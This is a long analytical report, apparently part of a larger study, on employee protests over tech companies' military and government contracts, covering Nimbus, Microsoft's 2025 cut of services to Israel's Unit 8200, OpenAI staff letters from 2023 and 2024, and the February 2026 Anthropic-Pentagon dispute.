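Israel signed the contracts in May 2021, a few days before the announcement on May 24. Google and Amazon employees objected to Israeli military contracts in general that month, but the first letter to name Nimbus appeared nearly five months later, on October 12. The largest known demonstration, in San Francisco on December 14, 2023, drew hundreds of people, most of them from outside the company. The employee actions with the most known participants were the May 2021 objection, with roughly 500 Amazon signatures, and the October letter, with about 400. The sit-ins of April 16, 2024 involved far fewer people, who took much greater risks.

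Fighting in Gaza fits the timing of the protests better than secrecy, which can't explain the lag because the government announced both the award and the military's role from the beginning. Employees wrote their first letters during the war of May 2021, and the campaign grew into sit-ins during the war that began in October 2023. The letter of October 2021 has no obvious trigger and may have taken months to organise across two companies.

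No rival had refused the work before any of these protests. In April 2021, Oracle and Microsoft went to court to try to delay the announcement that they had lost the contract. The closest thing to a test of the rival-action hypothesis came in September 2025, when Microsoft restricted its own services to the Israeli military. Employees at Google and Amazon could then cite a competitor's example, but no protest on the scale of April 2024 is known to have followed.

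## Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender, so it never accepted the clauses that stop Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services. It continued to sell to the Israeli Ministry of Defense under its standard terms, which forbid certain uses. In September 2025 it enforced those terms by disabling some of the services it supplied to an Israeli intelligence unit. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, but the decision came seven weeks after a press investigation, so the effect of the protest is harder to judge.

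### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft employees founded the No Azure for Apartheid campaign in 2024, according to The National (2026). Its public petition, *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide*, demanded that Microsoft end all Azure contracts with the Israeli military and government, disclose its ties to Israel and submit them to an independent audit, call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, and protect employees who speak up for Palestinians. The first demand would have cut off civilian ministries as well as the military.

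The war best explains when the protest began. According to the campaign, Microsoft signed a three-year, $133 million contract with the ministry in 2021, but no organised protest against it is known from the next two years. In *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (Alvarez, 2025), Anna Hattle, one of the organisers, says employees had been pressing managers about military contracts since the war began. No rival had refused such work. The campaign's name echoes No Tech for Apartheid, so its founders were probably learning from protesters at Google and Amazon rather than responding to a decision by either company.

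On October 24, 2024, the group held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft, which had not authorised the event, dismissed two of the organisers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, that night.

The protests grew after February 18, 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in choosing bombing targets. According to internal company data, the military's use of AI models through Azure had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Six days after the report, five employees stood up at a staff meeting in T-shirts that together spelled "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* (Biesecker, 2025) reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, kept talking while two men led them out.

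In April, Microsoft employee Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event and called Mustafa Suleyman, then head of its AI division, a war profiteer. Microsoft dismissed her and a colleague within days. In May an engineer, Joe Lopez, shouted at Nadella during the opening speech of Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and emailed thousands of colleagues. Microsoft dismissed him too. Fortune (2025) reported that protesters disrupted at least three executives' talks at the conference. The campaign accused Microsoft of blocking internal emails about Gaza, and Microsoft replied that it was trying to reduce mass emails to people who had not opted in to such discussions.

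By October 2025 the campaign counted more than 2,100 signatures on its internal petition, a little under 1 percent of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees. More than 200 people had also pledged to refuse support requests from the Israeli military. Such a pledge threatens the work more directly than a signature, though Microsoft could have given the requests to other staff. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* put the number of current and former employees who protested around the Build conference at about 15,000. That is hard to believe, since the campaign itself claimed far fewer signatures.

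### Two reviews

Microsoft first answered its critics in a public statement on May 15, 2025. It acknowledged supplying Israel's Ministry of Defense with cloud and AI services, including translation (Microsoft, 2025). It also said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees but could not see what the military did on its own servers or on the Nimbus cloud.

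On August 6, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, that Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people, and that its goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

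The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit almost daily to build a separate, secured area within Azure. By July 2025 the military held about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

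Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud services to the ministry, and Microsoft's later findings further contradicted it.

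On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review, saying the new allegations were precise enough to need one.

### The encampment and the office

The most confrontational protests came after Microsoft had ordered that review. On August 19, current and former employees and outside supporters set up an encampment on a plaza at the Redmond headquarters. Police broke it up the next day. Freeman and Halverson reported 18 arrests in *Protesters occupy Microsoft HQ over Israel ties again; 18 arrested*, while GeekWire later reported 20. That Sunday, protesters in kayaks gathered on Lake Washington outside the homes of Nadella and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

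On August 26, seven people occupied Smith's office until police removed and arrested them. Smith told reporters that only two were current Microsoft employees and argued that the group did not represent the workforce. He said such actions were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention". Microsoft dismissed four employees that week, bringing the dismissals reported since October 2024 to at least nine.

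### The service cut of September 25

Smith (2025) announced in a memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the Israeli ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. He explained that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". In 2018, when Smith defended Microsoft's military work during the JEDI dispute, he did not name any use that the company would refuse.

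Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry, and continued to supply software, professional services, Azure storage, AI services such as translation, and cybersecurity work. Nasr, the dismissed organiser, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected only a small part of the contract. Another organiser told Alvarez that the military still had more than 600 Microsoft subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of those subscriptions, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

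The immediate effect on the surveillance was probably small. An Israeli security official said the military's capabilities had suffered no damage. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, intending to put them on Amazon's cloud.

### Why Microsoft acted

The press investigation was most likely the immediate cause. Microsoft ordered the second review nine days after publication, before the encampment or the occupation. Smith thanked The Guardian in his memo and wrote that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access. The evidence he described, on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, came from Microsoft's own business records. The first review could have found that evidence in May. Either the reviewers did not know what to look for, or, as Globes suggests, managers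 in Israel had not been open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing.

Staff protest alone had not been enough. Microsoft had responded to more than a year of it with dismissals and a review that cleared the company. But the May statement named employees' concerns among the reasons for that first review. Hattle said Microsoft published the statement the same afternoon workers delivered a petition to executives. A review that involved dozens of interviews must have begun well before then, so the petition could have affected when Microsoft published the findings but not whether it investigated.

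Organisers also point out that the cut came within a month of the August protests. But it also came seven weeks after the article, by which time lawyers had been able to examine the records, so the timing supports both explanations. Alvarez, who sympathises with the campaign, concedes that Microsoft would not have acted without the reporting. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to respond to the article with another denial, because thousands of its staff were waiting for the answer.

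The reporters got part of their evidence from internal documents and sources at Microsoft. It isn't public who supplied it or whether they were connected to the campaign. If they were employees who objected to the work, their leaks did more to change the company's decision than any demonstration.

Investors had much less influence. In July 2025, 60 shareholders with about $80 million of stock asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. They held about 0.002 percent of the company, which was then worth close to $4 trillion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a far larger investor, backed a shareholder proposal on human rights risks only around the annual meeting in December, after the cut.

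European law may have mattered more than Microsoft has acknowledged. The EU's data protection rules cover companies that process personal data through a European establishment, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Smith's memo mentioned Dutch storage, and Globes reported that Microsoft feared legal trouble in Europe. But Microsoft has given only its terms of service and its principles as reasons, and the recordings had been in Europe for some time before it acted. The law probably became a pressing concern once the article had made the storage public.

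The decision also cost Microsoft little. The company estimated internally in 2023 that the work with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, well under 0.1 percent of its revenue. Microsoft faced no penalty like those in the Nimbus contract. This report grades the outcome as a partial change. Staff protest contributed to it, but the press evidence was decisive.

### From the cut to December 2026

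The day after Smith's memo, Human Rights Watch and five other groups wrote to Microsoft. They called the cut a positive step and asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In May 2026, EFF complained that Microsoft had still not explained exactly which services it had suspended.

That month Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, left after four years in the post. Globes reported that he left after headquarters had investigated the office's dealings with the ministry, that several governance managers had also left, and that Microsoft had temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. Microsoft's announcement, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), praised his record and did not mention the investigation. No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of scapegoating a few individuals and repeated its demand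 that the company cut all ties. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that organisers were still making that demand in August, a year after the encampment.

Microsoft finished the outside review in early June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged and added procedural steps to the earlier partial change. Microsoft would strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts and reexamine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. An employee with a clearance may learn how a customer uses the technology but be legally barred from telling headquarters. Microsoft had also opened a channel for staff to report possible misuse anonymously. Julius Shan, one of the dismissed employees, had already argued that companies use internal channels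 to placate workers. The Decoder noted that the investigators never examined the stored data. Microsoft said this was to protect its customer's privacy, but it means the company has confirmed only parts of what The Guardian reported.

The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. It also reported that defence units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Most of the work that Microsoft's employees objected to may therefore leave the company.

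## Letters from AI laboratory staff on governance, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took less than five days to overturn a decision about who should run the company. They had help from Microsoft, which later dismissed employees of its own who had protested over Gaza. In 2024, much smaller groups from OpenAI and other AI laboratories wrote letters about their right to criticise their employers and about a California safety bill, but they had less leverage and won less.

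### The staff against the board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold its products. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On Friday, November 17, four directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They relied partly on a report in which one of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra (2026) described the report in its coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of the evidence about that weekend comes from the trial.

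Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and quit, and the head of research and several researchers also quit. A Microsoft executive wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too, according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors, testified that the board heard the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The directors never persuaded executives or staff that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

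Late on Sunday, after the board had appointed a second interim chief executive, Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. The staff letter appeared on Monday. The signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warned that they might move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone. To stay, they required all the directors to resign after appointing new independent ones and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the passage. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

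The directors held out for another day. According to the letter, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, so its directors could reasonably think that a badly led company was worse than none. But on Tuesday night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. This reversed the dismissal and gave the staff nearly everything they had asked for, although D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board.

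### Why the directors believed the threat

Microsoft had offered to make up for the unvested shares that employees would lose by resigning. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file on Monday morning. The company estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

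OpenAI also had little of value without its staff. The board could not have replaced 97 percent of the workforce, and a team that moved to Microsoft could have resumed work quickly because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and already held a licence to its technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a prediction that OpenAI would become "a shell of what it once was" if the people behind its products left.

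Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She probably meant that letting OpenAI collapse would no longer have stopped the work, because the same people would have continued it under Altman at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Sutskever, another director, testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary".

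This is stronger evidence than we have for any of the contract disputes, including Diane Greene's remarks about Maven, because the people who made the decision gave the threat as a reason. It doesn't show that the staff's threat was the only cause. Nadella testified that he was worried employees would leave en masse, and he vetted candidates for the new board. Investors were also considering a lawsuit, Fortune (2023) reported.

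The dismissal triggered the protest, since employees were already threatening to resign that weekend, before Nadella's announcement. Microsoft's decision then strengthened the protest by giving employees somewhere else to work.

### The share sale and the pressure to sign

Many signers had a large financial interest in Altman's return. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The sale could have closed within weeks, but Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that his dismissal had put it in doubt.

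Some staff later said openly that money mattered. In Business Insider interviews relayed by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee called the threat to leave for Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech reports that others told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign, and that most had not wanted to work at Microsoft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, also said there was pressure.

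The pressure would have grown as the list lengthened. Each new signature made it more likely that the company would empty and its shares become worthless, which gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. Refusing was also becoming conspicuous, while Altman looked likely to return as their boss. So 97 percent is a poor estimate of how many employees thought he was the right chief executive. But the interviews are few and anonymous, so they can't show how common any of these motives was. Many employees may simply have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that had given them almost no explanation.

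It is also unclear how much of the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was a bluff. Those who disliked the idea of working there could still have left OpenAI, either by taking Microsoft's offer for a few months before moving on or by going straight to another laboratory.

### Why a contract dispute is different

The OpenAI letter shows that employees can defeat the people with formal authority over a company if enough of them threaten to leave at once and can afford to do it. But the conditions were unusually good, because OpenAI's top executives and its largest investor wanted the same result as the staff, and the directors had hardly any allies inside the company. Employees who oppose a contract normally have both their executives and investors against them.

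The financial incentives also differed from those in protests against contracts. Reinstating Altman protected the value of the signers' shares, whereas cancelling a contract would usually lower the value of employees' shares, if it affected it at all. No competitor has offered to hire an entire workforce because it objects to a customer. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's engineers for what they could build, and would have had no such reason to hire employees who were refusing to build something.

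Contract campaigns have had far less support than the OpenAI letter, with about one employee in twenty signing the Maven letter. OpenAI's directors could also reverse their decision without having to compensate a customer. The OpenAI case is good evidence of what AI researchers could do to an employer if nearly all of them agreed, but very weak evidence that OpenAI's staff could make the company give up a government customer.

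### OpenAI's exit agreements

The new board worried some employees who worked on safety. Rosie Campbell, who studied the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Nadella, who had proposed mostly business leaders for the board, told the court, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, left OpenAI. The company soon disbanded the team, which had researched how to keep very powerful AI under control.

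That month Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, published the terms that OpenAI asked departing employees to accept. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned. In a passage that Willison quotes, Piper thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars. Because of the secrecy, former employees who knew the terms could not warn their colleagues.

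OpenAI apologised within days. Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and described "high-pressure tactics" used to get former employees to sign. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) covered the documents on May 23. By the end of May OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms, and a spokesperson confirmed this to The Markup (2024) that summer. According to VentureBeat, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee, made up largely of its directors, the week before employees published their letter.

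### The right to warn letter, June 2024

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom was still there. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity that people had already earned.
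- Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

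The signers argued that existing whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The letter's signers had almost no power to threaten OpenAI with resignations. Eight of the thirteen had already left their companies, and the four who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names. They could threaten disclosure, since the letter's fourth principle claimed a right to go public as long as no adequate anonymous process existed, but they disclosed little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint to the press, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper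 testing, which Microsoft denied. A supporter could reply that people under confidentiality agreements can hardly publish the evidence, which was the letter's main point, but without that evidence outsiders could not judge how serious the concerns were.

Aschenbrenner's account gave some support to the fear of retaliation. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his claim that OpenAI had dismissed him earlier that year for taking security concerns to the board, after questioning him about his team's "loyalty to the company". OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, which he denied.

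OpenAI acted on the non-disparagement terms before the letter was published, so the letter did not cause their removal. Piper's reporting and the leaked documents behind it are a better explanation. No laboratory is known to have adopted the four principles as a set, and no change by employers can be clearly traced to the letter.

The letter had more influence on legislators. On June 18 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by quoting the letter's first three paragraphs. The bill would prohibit developers from stopping employees from reporting suspected violations to the state attorney general, or from punishing those who did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told The Markup that she had helped add these protections because people in the industry felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements.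 In July a group of former OpenAI employees also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate the agreements.

### The letter for SB 1047, September 2024

SB 1047 applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The bill required them to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation. In August, former employees responded with the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), which contrasted OpenAI's opposition with its rival Anthropic's willingness to work on the bill.

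On September 9, 2024, after both houses of California's legislature had passed the AI bill, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signers included Hinton, Leike and the head of legal at Musk's company xAI (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

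For OpenAI's employees, signing meant publicly contradicting their employer. But the decision belonged to Governor Gavin Newsom, and because the signers did not work for him, they could not pressure him by threatening to quit. They could only offer their expertise, and many others advised him against the bill, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the mayor of San Francisco and the prominent Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on September 29, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how risky their uses were. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

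California enacted a successor, SB 53, in 2025. It kept whistleblower protections but relied more on companies publishing safety information, and a supporter quoted by the California State Senate praised it for building on the companies' "voluntary commitments". The employees' statement may have helped keep the subject under discussion, but a year of negotiation with the industry probably did more to get a law passed.

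Laboratory staff have continued to appeal directly to governments. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees asked California's attorney general to intervene in the company's planned restructuring, which they called a "palpable threat" to its nonprofit mission, according to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025). Unlike Newsom in 2024, the attorney general had a decision to make about OpenAI itself. Later that year he and his Delaware counterpart approved a restructuring that left the nonprofit's board in control, although the nonprofit held a minority of the shares. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of several laboratories, this time including senior executives, asked the US government to help prepare for slowing AI development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

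## Anthropic's refusal and the letters of February 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four AI laboratories to accept the same contract wording, and one of them, Anthropic, publicly refused. Within days, hundreds of employees at two of its competitors, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter asking their own leaders to refuse too. No earlier campaign was so clearly about a competitor's decision, so this is the best available test of whether such decisions set off protest. The effect of Anthropic's refusal is hard to separate from other causes, however, because in the same two weeks employees also learned what the Pentagon wanted from their own companies and what it might do to a company that refused.

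### The awards of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it made awards of the same size to Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The money was for "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, but the announcement did not specify the tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The sums were small for the companies. The maximum value of OpenAI's contract was about 2 percent of its annualised revenue at the time, and the Pentagon did not guarantee to spend the full amount.

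No letter or petition against these awards is known at any of the four companies. Part of the reason is probably that Silicon Valley's taboo on working with the Defense Department had fallen away, according to Fortune (2025). The awards also gave employees very little to object to. The nearest thing to a protest was the Alphabet Workers Union's objection in December to Google supplying Gemini for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the service in its first five months.

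Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon wanted them to accept a broader standard, "all lawful uses", for both unclassified and classified work, but by mid-February only xAI had reportedly done so. Officials said they were confident Google and OpenAI would follow, but people closer to the talks told Axios this was less clear. One of them thought the wording hardly mattered for unclassified work, because people mostly wanted help with their slides.

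### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's model, Claude, was the only one available on the Pentagon's classified systems, through a partnership with Palantir. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The date comes from a later court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

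The dispute became public on February 15, when Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off after months of negotiation. A senior official said the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The official also claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude in its raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Anthropic denied this.

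Four days later the Pentagon was threatening to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would restrict the use of Claude in defence work, including by contractors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. It suggested, before anyone had protested, that they might also fear a revolt among their engineers like the one over Maven.

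On Monday, February 23, The New York Times, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Google was close to a deal. xAI signed an agreement for classified work at about the same time. On Tuesday, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on Thursday.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each red line. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, so requiring uses to be lawful would not protect against this. On weapons, he argued mostly that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he thought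 such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He added that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, since one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other, to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards, implied that Claude was essential.

This was a narrow refusal by a company deeply involved in military work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's own staff had much influence on the refusal. One source told Axios of unease among the company's engineers about working with the Pentagon, but there is no known petition, and Amodei had his own reasons for holding out.

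### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Google and OpenAI employees' letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared that week. It said the Pentagon was playing the companies off against one another: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." The letter argued that this could work only while employees did not know where people at the other companies stood, and it was meant to tell them. The signers asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

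The demand was much narrower than the Maven signers' demand in 2018 that Google never build warfare technology. A signer in 2026 could support nearly all military uses of AI and still agree with the whole letter. The letter also credited Google and OpenAI with a refusal that neither had announced, perhaps as an indirect way of asking for one.

The organisers said they did not work for any AI company and had no ties to a political party or advocacy group. They verified that all signers currently worked at Google or OpenAI, then let them choose whether to publish their names. About half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. This made the letter more credible than the anonymous Microsoft letter about JEDI.

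The number of signatures rose quickly. By 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, a few hours after Amodei's statement, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget reported over 450 signatures the next day, almost 400 of them from Google. Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) lists 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on Saturday. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March 10, while TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost a thousand.

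Most of the signatures came from Google, but it is a far larger company than OpenAI. Saturday's figures amount to about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce and at least roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's, which Axios estimated at fewer than 10,000 people. In 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. The 2026 letter contained no threat to resign, and so few signatures gave neither company's management reason to expect a mass departure.

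About half of all the signatures came after Friday, by which time the government had punished Anthropic and OpenAI had made its own deal. Between Friday and Saturday, the OpenAI count grew faster than Google's, from more than 50 to 93, as one would expect if some employees were reacting to their own company's decision, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

### The unions' letter

Early on Friday a second coalition published its own letter. The coalition included the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, No Tech for Apartheid and No Azure for Apartheid, which between them organise at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It urged the three companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms if they, or the AI laboratories they invest in, entered further contracts with it. Those laboratories included OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a stake.

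The groups also asked the companies to disclose their contracts with Homeland Security and its two immigration agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes this as an attempt to connect Anthropic's stand to existing campaigns over deportation. Most of these groups had existed for years, and Anthropic's refusal let them repeat old demands to a larger audience. Compared with the first letter, theirs is therefore weaker evidence that a rival's action can start a protest.

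The article also reported support for limits from outside the companies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had directed Project Maven, wrote that no large language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for regulation of such weapons, called Anthropic's standards only "a bare minimum of responsible conduct".

### What moved people to sign

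There is a strong case that a rival's action triggered the protest. Google and OpenAI had held Pentagon contracts since the previous summer, but their employees are not known to have organised jointly against those contracts. Employees at both companies acted within two weeks of learning of Anthropic's refusal, adopted its two red lines, and named Anthropic in the letter.

The letter appeared seven or eight months after the awards of June and July 2025, but the demand it protested was new. Hegseth's directive dated from January, and the press did not report the "all lawful" standard as a condition for all four laboratories until the middle of February. Staff could not have objected in 2025 to terms that nobody had yet put to their employers. They protested those terms early, since neither Google nor OpenAI had agreed to them when the letter appeared.

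Employees may also have signed for reasons other than Anthropic's refusal. The letter complained of pressure from the Department of War, and many signers may have been reacting to the government's threats more than to Anthropic's example. Google employees had also just read that their company was close to a deal.

Still, most of this became public because Anthropic refused. If it had signed, Google and OpenAI would probably have negotiated the same wording in private, and their staff would have found out afterwards, if at all. The refusal gave employees an example to follow, as Google's exit from JEDI had done for Microsoft employees, but it also revealed what the Pentagon was asking of their own employers. I put more weight on the disclosure, because people can object to a contract without an example, but they need to know what is in it. Either way, the protest would very probably not have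 happened that week without a rival's decision.

### The day of the deadline

On Friday, February 27, about four hours before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, although a public petition that reproduced the employees' letter, *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), said it had.

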